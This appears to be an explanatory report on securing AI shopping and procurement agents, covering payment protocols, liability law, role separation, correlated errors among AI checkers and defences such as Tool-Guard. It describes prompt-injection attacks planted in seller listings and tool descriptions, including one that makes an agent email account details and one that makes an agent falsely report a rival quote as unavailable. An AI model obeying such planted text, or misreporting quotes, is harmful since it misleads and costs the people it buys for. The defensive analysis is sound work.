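A company can update all the agents in a system if they belong to it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, stress that an organisation loses this control when its agents deal with other organisations. For example, its finance department can change its own records but can't make a supplier's software discard a mandate already stored there.

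### Other payment schemes

OpenAI and Stripe announced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, it connects an AI assistant directly to a merchant's checkout and to Stripe's payment system, while AP2 adds mandates to other systems and doesn't depend on one payment method. Stripe's payment credential for the protocol is limited to one seller, a maximum amount and a period of time. It therefore restricts where money can go, but specifies less than an AP2 checkout mandate about which products the shopper would accept.

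OpenAI first used the protocol for Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. The Agentic Shift's *Building Trust for Agent-Led Purchases* reports that OpenAI later stepped back from handling purchases directly and sent shoppers to other companies' apps. The protocol can still be used without Instant Checkout, but the change suggests that controlling payments was easier than running a shopping service.

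Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol deals mainly with identity. It protects sellers from false buyers by helping them tell recognised shopping agents from malicious programs. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2. According to The Agentic Shift's *The checkout page is gone*, it builds on AP2 and Mastercard's existing Agent Pay service.

| Scheme | Main evidence it provides | What a dishonest seller could still do |
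|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The shopper's conditions, the seller's offer and the payment approval | Lie about quality, or fail to deliver |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A payment credential for one seller and a maximum amount | The same, up to the maximum |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's identity | Cheat a correctly identified agent |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | What the shopper authorised | Cheat within the authorised conditions |

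These schemes can work together, since a merchant may want to know both who an agent is and what it is allowed to buy. However, they all check the buyer's side more closely than the seller's. This is understandable, because card companies already screen merchants and can expel those with too many disputes. Those measures help much less with a seller that has just registered under a new name.

### Who bears the loss

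Payment law in the US, the UK and the EU protects customers strongly against unauthorised payments but much less against authorised ones. If a thief steals a card, the bank usually covers most of the loss. But if a manipulated agent makes a purchase within its mandate, the bank can argue that the customer authorised it. The customer then bears the loss at first and has to recover it from the seller or through rules about bad goods.

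| Place | Protection against unauthorised payments | Best routes when a seller lies or doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|
| US | Prompt reporting generally limits a consumer's loss to $50 | A credit card dispute over goods that didn't arrive as agreed |
| UK | The bank must normally refund the payment | For credit card purchases of items priced above £100 and up to £30,000, a claim against the card issuer |
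| EU | A consumer generally bears at most €50 | Contract and consumer rights against the seller, and card disputes |

In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and bank transfers. Its rules generally treat a payment as authorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. An AI agent isn't legally a person, so it is uncertain how this rule applies, but a consumer who deliberately gave an agent access would probably struggle to argue that its purchases were unauthorised. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, warns that agent payments may expose new gaps in the Act.

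Credit cards give US consumers more protection. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, they can dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't delivered as agreed, even if they authorised the payment. They usually have 60 days to do this from the first statement that shows the charge, so an agent that doesn't test a purchase for three months could miss the deadline.

In the UK, section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act is especially useful against false listings because it makes the credit card issuer jointly liable with the seller for misrepresentation and breach of contract. The claim can fail if there is another company between the card issuer and the seller, so it may matter whether the agent pays the shop directly or the agent's provider buys the item and resells it.

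UK banks must also reimburse many fraud victims who sent a bank transfer themselves, up to £85,000. The scheme excludes card payments, digital currencies and ordinary disputes with legitimate sellers. It is designed for cases where a fraudster deceived the customer, and it is unclear whether it applies when a seller deceived only the customer's software.

EU and UK law also let customers ask for a refund of a payment initiated by the seller, such as a card charge, if they never agreed to an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably expect. They have eight weeks to ask. A shopper whose agent signed a $150 ceiling for a $100 job might therefore have a claim, although the bank could argue that the shopper should have expected any charge below the agreed ceiling.

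Consumers in the EU and the UK can also cancel many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This is the only one of these rights that helps with an unwise purchase from an honest seller. For digital products, the right often ends once the customer agrees to immediate delivery, so an agent that ticks the consent box may give up the customer's right to cancel.

Most of these rules mainly protect consumers, so they would do little for the market research firm. It would have to rely on its contract with the seller, the card network's dispute process and the terms of the agent's provider. If it paid an anonymous seller abroad in digital currency, it would probably have a valid claim but nobody to recover the money from.

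### The banks' warning

On September 22, 2026, six banks (Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank) warned that shopping agents could increase scams, fraud and breaches of privacy. They said the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They wrote that customers didn't know whether they would be protected or whom to contact if something went wrong.

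The banks singled out agents that ask for a customer's card details and type them into websites. These agents hold a number that works almost anywhere, so the benefits of a single-merchant credential are lost. The banks also objected to agents that steer customers toward payment methods with weaker protection. Customers could then lose the right to a refund, even when buying from the same shop at the same price.

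Banks have proposed disclosing when an agent takes part in a transaction and explaining more about how agents decide. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) reports that they also want a record of the customer's instructions, the authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment. AP2's mandates could supply much of this record, though not proof of delivery. A complete record would show whether an agent exceeded its authority, but lawmakers or contracts would still have to settle who pays for a bad purchase made within that authority.

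The banks have commercial reasons to raise these concerns. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества*, reports that they expect agents to cause more payment disputes, which are expensive to handle. They could also lose contact with their customers. Daniela Hawkins of the consultancy Capco told American Banker that people might open an AI agent by default instead of their bank's app. Still, the uncertainty about liability is real. Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* also says that traditional assumptions about liability no longer hold when agents act for people.

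*Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard had already released products for managing the risks of agents, and were working with the payment company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents. In October, Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, said that consumers would have to gain confidence in agents by using them, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). His prediction is about whether people will use agents, not who should pay when one makes a bad purchase.

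In the same month, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts, so some customers had not waited for common standards. An agent with a full bank login may be able to do far more than one authorised only to buy one pair of sneakers for less than $200.

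## Dividing a purchase among separate roles

A spending cap limits the loss from a bad purchase, but the same agent may still choose the seller, place the order and decide whether the delivery was satisfactory. A company can split these jobs among several programs or people, as accounts departments do, mainly to guard against dishonest employees. With agents, the split helps mainly because only some of the decisions are exposed to what the seller writes, so manipulating one program isn't enough to complete a purchase.

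### Who reads what

The table applies this to the market research firm's purchase of appliance data.

| Role | Reads | Does | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the need | The firm's task and budget | Writes the criteria and the delivery test | Listings |
| Finding sellers | The criteria and the listings | Fills in a form for each tool and recommends one | The budget and the wallet |
| Approving | The criteria, the budget, verified facts from the forms, outside prices | Approves or refuses one exact order | Sellers' prose and messages |
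| Paying | The approval, the spending limits, the payee's details on file | Pays once | Listings and messages |
| Testing the delivery | The order, the delivered file, outside sources | Counts and tests the rows | The invoice and the seller's status messages |
| Auditing | All the records | Rechecks some purchases and can suspend the agent | The wallet |

An employee might require prices to be no more than seven days old. Writing the criteria down before the search keeps sellers from influencing them. The component that finds sellers has to read whatever they write, so it is the easiest to manipulate. It therefore holds no money and isn't given the $200 budget, which it could otherwise reveal. The tester is a separate role because many frauds can be detected only by checking the goods, like the defective lots in the simulation that Fan and colleagues ran.

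Only the search, and perhaps part of the testing, needs a language model. An ordinary program can make the payment and handle much of the approval. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) describes a verifier that stores each requirement as a condition a program can check, then tests the final decision against all of them within microseconds. Such a program is immune to flattery but enforces only the requirements that somebody wrote down. The paper also compares the verifier with an AI checker, and counts an unreadable answer from that checker as no objection. A payment system should instead refuse to pay when the checker's answer is unreadable.

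The approval must also cover one exact order. Otherwise the searching agent could get approval for 5,000 records at two cents each and then order them at three cents each. *WeClawArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work for different users, requires the buyer's, seller's and approver's records of a deal to match on the item, quantity, unit price and approval number.

### What the approver should see

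An approver that reads the seller's description can be misled by the same sentence that misled the agent recommending the seller. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) tested a step in which an AI model cleans the descriptions of agent skills before another model chooses among them. The step reduced successful fake recommendations from 68 of 149 cases (46%) to 13 (9%). With the step in place, misleading descriptions succeeded in none of 385 cases.

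The claims that remain after praise is removed may still be false. If the searching agent copies a false "updated daily" from the listing into a box marked "Update frequency", the approver receives the same false claim. Each entry on the form should therefore include its source. An entry such as "18 of 20 sampled prices matched the shops' websites today" gives the approver useful evidence. The approver can treat a box that contains only the seller's claim, such as "Daily, according to the seller", as empty.

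Verified facts cost money. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a market in which agents buy them. Its example prices are £0.03 for a certified profile of a supplier's reputation and £0.05 for a certificate of a product's materials and origin. Either price would be trivial for a $100 order but would exceed the price of a single two-cent record.

### Forty orders at 20% above the market price

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an invented example of how a purchase can pass many sensible checks. A manufacturer's agent reorders supplies when stock runs low and may spend up to 50,000 Indian rupees per order. One vendor's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows the instruction and buys from that vendor at 20% above the market price, forty times before the monthly review.

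If every order is at the limit, the market price of each is 50,000/1.2, or about INR 41,667. The company then overpays by about INR 8,333 per order, or about INR 333,000 in total.

| Check | Effect on the forty orders |
|---|---|
| Limit of INR 50,000 per order | None, because every order complies |
| List of approved sellers | None, if the vendor is already on it |
| Match of order, receipt and invoice | None, because all three agree |
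| Test of the goods | None, because the goods are fine |
| Second AI that reads the same catalogue page | Unreliable, because it may obey the same instruction |
| Quotes that a separate component gets from rivals | Stops the first order |
| Comparison with an outside price | Stops the first order, if the tolerance is below 20% |
| Limit on total spending | Stops some of the orders |
| Monthly review | Finds the problem after all forty |

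Independent quotes help only if the component that requests them hasn't read the vendor's page. A rule requiring the agent to collect several quotes would fail, because the manipulated agent would report that the rival had no quote to offer.

A cumulative limit helps less when the company normally places many orders. A limit of INR 200,000 a month would stop the agent after four orders and keep the overpayment to about INR 33,000. But this agent reorders whenever stock runs low, so forty orders a month may be normal. Those would cost INR 1.67 million at market prices, and a monthly limit 10% above that would still allow 36 of the overpriced orders. Cumulative limits are therefore much better at stopping unnecessary orders than at stopping inflated prices.

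A price benchmark works better here, but a vendor can get around a badly designed one. If the company accepts any price within 5% of the last one it paid, the vendor can raise its price by 4.7% four times and reach the same 20%. The company should compare prices with an outside source, or with a figure that past purchases from the same vendor can't change.

Public purchasing data also suggest that people exploit limits on individual orders. Villamil and Kertész found that in the Philippine markets with the most interconnected patterns of suspicious bidding, 20% of contracts had budgets within 5% below an approval limit, compared with 10% in markets without such patterns. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) looked for buyers in Colombia who split a large purchase into several small ones. Purchases just below a threshold were slightly more likely to have a related order with the same supplier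 within 45 days, but splitting explained little of the clustering below thresholds.

A more common trick may be to enlarge the contract later. Colombian law lets buyers add up to 50% to a contract's value after the award. Of the contracts clustered just below the tender threshold, 49% received an addition, nearly 10 percentage points more than comparable contracts with no sign of manipulation. A cumulative limit for an agent should therefore count additions to old orders as well as new orders.

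### Why two AI checkers may miss the same fraud

Suppose a company has two AI checkers, and each misses 20% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of frauds (20% of 20%) get past both. If the second checker copies the first one's answer half the time and judges independently otherwise, 12% get past both (half of 20% plus half of 4%). The second checker then gives the company only half the improvement that an independent one would.

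Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a general formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of zero gives the 4% in the example, and a correlation of 0.5 gives the 12%.

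Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge true and false statements from five datasets. The correlation between the models' errors was about 0.25. At that correlation, 8% of frauds would get past both checkers in the example, twice as many as if the checkers' errors were independent.

Buying the two checkers from different developers may help less than expected. When the researchers judged the statements from the models' internal activity instead of their answers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the internal activity it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models matters a lot. Choosing a more accurate checker often helps more than choosing a more different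 one. If the second checker in the example missed 10% of frauds instead of 20%, with the correlation still at 0.25, the share of frauds missed by both would fall from 8% to 5%.

Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the judgments of nine models from seven families with the majority view of 100 people. The task was to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent votes in a panel is k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is that correlation, and it gives about 2.2 votes for the nine models. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they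 were wrong 9% of the time.

The same thing happened with questions about Colombian law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Better models may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

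None of these studies tested purchases, and their questions weren't written to fool a particular pair of models. Deliberate fraud could make the problem worse, because a seller that knows which two models a company uses can test draft listings on both and publish only one that fools both. Both checkers would then miss the fraud, even if their errors are only weakly correlated on average.

As with human approvers, a second check is most useful when it draws on different evidence from the first. The supervising agent in Anthropic's office shop mostly lacked such evidence. Even a simple program that compares the price with an outside quote can catch an inflated price that two models both accept.

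Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A company could ask a checker whether a file's prices are at most a week old, then separately whether they are more than a week old. If the checker answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. But a checker misled by the seller's false claim will still pass if its two answers are consistent.

### Keeping plans away from sellers' descriptions

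Researchers have tested one kind of separation fairly thoroughly. An agent normally reads the descriptions of all its tools together, so one tool's description can affect how the agent uses the others. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backup tool whose description includes an instruction to email the user's account details to an address before any bank transfer. The agent may send the email without using the backup tool.

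Their defence, Tool-Guard, uses isolated planning, which means that the agent plans with some tool descriptions hidden from it:

1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending an email.
2. One AI check asks whether the action fits the user's request and the steps so far. Another asks whether details such as an account number came from the user or from earlier results. Neither check reads the tool descriptions.
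3. If the action fails a check, Tool-Guard moves the tool that the agent wanted to use to a separate list. The agent then plans once with each list, so descriptions in one list can't influence how it uses tools in the other.

Shi and colleagues altered about 40% of the tool descriptions in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel and office work. With GPT-4o mini, the attack succeeded in 10.3% of tasks without the Tool-Guard defence and in none with it. When they used software to keep improving the malicious descriptions, the best attack succeeded in 15.5% of tasks without Tool-Guard and 2.1% with it. In five runs with three models, the attack's average success rate with Tool-Guard was between 0.4% and 1.5%.

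The attacks still reduced the share of tasks the agents completed. With Tool-Guard, GPT-4o completed 69% of its tasks when there was no attack and 55% during one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 62% and 38%. A seller that can't steal anything may therefore still keep an agent from finishing its work.

In a further test with GPT-4o, the checks alone stopped attacks as well as the full system did, but the agent completed only 27% of its tasks under attack, compared with 59% when it could also replan with separate lists. This suggests that the security came from the checks and that the isolation helped the agent complete its tasks.

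Tool-Guard would do little against ordinary promotional language. If a user wants a weather forecast and the agent picks a tool because its listing says "world-class", the choice fits the request and uses no suspicious details, so it should pass both checks. The tests also used only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently to both the attacks and the defence.

Other designs hide sellers' text more strictly. According to *SPA* (2026), ACE plans from the user's request alone and describes the tools it would need before it sees any real ones. A separate stage then matches each description to an installed tool. In CaMeL, one model turns the request into a program, and a second model reads untrusted content but can't change the program. Both designs keep a seller from rewriting the task. However, the system still has to choose among the sellers that fit the plan, and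 praise in their text could presumably influence that choice.

### Procurement designs that nobody has tested properly

Several recent papers propose complete purchasing systems but support them with worked scenarios instead of controlled tests. In most of them, the agent proposes a purchase and something else releases the money. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Compliance*, describe a product of their company, ChainIT, in which separate software reserves money against the spending limit and issues a single-use permission for one exact transaction. *TessPay* (2026) describes a system that holds the payment in escrow until it has verified the agent's work.

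*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the agent itself. Its supply-chain agents must review a list of rules before each important action. One rule requires human approval for orders above $10,000, and another limits the agents to registered suppliers. In one of four scenarios, the purchasing agent correctly passed a $45,000 order to a manager.

The paper concludes that this kind of reasoning produces more consistent compliance than outside enforcement, but four scenarios can't establish that. A planted instruction that corrupts the agent's plan may also corrupt its review of the rules. In addition, one of the rules requires human confirmation for every purchase order, so the $10,000 threshold has no effect.

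*RAILS* (2026) describes an imaginary software job with a fee of $1,500. An AI judge and a human reviewer pass the work after looking at the code changes, but another verifier reports a failure, and the buyer keeps $200 of the fee. The example illustrates well why checks should use different evidence, but it doesn't show how often real checks would disagree.

Divided roles have been tested under controlled conditions only outside purchasing. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found that a system with four roles cut the success rate of harmful computer actions from 98% to 8%, but refused 11% of legitimate tasks.

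### Approval before a purchase or an audit after it

Every extra role adds time and expense. Tool-Guard used about 45% more tokens, the units of text that developers pay for, and took 3.7 times as long. A typical banking task took 15 seconds instead of 4. This overhead is acceptable for one order of office equipment, but could be a serious problem for an agent that makes thousands of small purchases.

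Human review is usually the most expensive part. If a person needs two minutes to review a purchase and costs $60 an hour, each review costs $2. Reviewing 1,000 tool purchases of $1 each would cost $2,000 to protect $1,000. Reviewing a random 2% of them would cost $40.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files and found that failures of human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request gave them too little information to make an informed decision. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the main alternative to human approval in commercial agents is often an AI reviewer over which the user has little or no control. This brings back the problem that the reviewer can make the same mistakes as the agent.

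Close supervision can make manipulation less effective. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, but they had to divide their attention between the agent's plan and its actions on the screen.

For small, frequent purchases, checking a sample afterwards is often better than requiring approval beforehand. The auditor can inspect the delivered file, which can reveal problems that an approver couldn't see in the listing. Sampling also works well against sellers that cheat repeatedly. Suppose an auditor checks a random tenth of the manufacturer's orders as they arrive and has an 80% chance of noticing an inflated price. Each overpriced order then has an 8% chance of exposing the scheme, and the chance that at least one of the forty does so is 96% (1 − 0.92⁴⁰). If the auditor suspends the agent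 at once, the average overpayment falls from INR 333,000 to about INR 100,000, and the auditor has to check only one or two orders on average. Checking the same sample at the end of the month would be too late to prevent any of the forty orders.

Darapaneni and colleagues offer a formula for how many actions an agent should take without review. If c is the cost of a review, h the expected loss from an unreviewed action and β a measure of how quickly errors spread, the cheapest unreviewed share is

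(c − h)/(2βh),

as long as the result is between 0 and 1. With a review cost of $1, an expected loss of 30 cents and a β of 1.5, the agent should make 78% of its purchases without review. If the expected loss is 80 cents, the share falls to 8%, and if it is $1 or more, someone should review everything. The formula is a useful way to think about the trade-off, but Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated its values for a real agent. It also assumes that a review catches every problem, which would make prior approval look better than it is.

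Some rules are easier to enforce in advance than others. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, suggest checking a rule before the purchase if software can see the relevant facts, apply a clear criterion and act in time. Spending thresholds and lists of approved sellers meet these conditions. Koch and Wellbrock leave the question of whether an agent ranks suppliers fairly to periodic audits and human judgment, because it doesn't meet them.

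An audit also needs good records. Koch and Wellbrock want each purchase to leave evidence of who authorised it, which rules applied, what information the agent had and exactly what it ordered. With such a record, the manufacturer's auditor could see that the agent had marked the same rival as unavailable forty times in a row, which an invoice and a receipt would not show.

Sampling is a poor defence against a single large loss. An auditor who checks a tenth of all orders will miss a one-off fraud at least 90% of the time, and may otherwise find it only after the money has gone. Prior approval makes more sense for expensive orders, changes to a supplier's bank details and tools that request access to the company's accounts. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), which examines when a shopping agent may buy without asking, varies other features that could reasonably lead an agent to check with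 the user first, including final sales, unrated sellers and suspiciously low prices.

Checks made after a purchase are more useful if the marketplace lets buyers cancel. Reid and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period for deals between agents from different organisations. If the manufacturer had 48 hours to cancel an order, it could avoid the loss on any overpriced order found in a daily audit. Sellers of data would probably object, since a buyer could copy a file before returning it.
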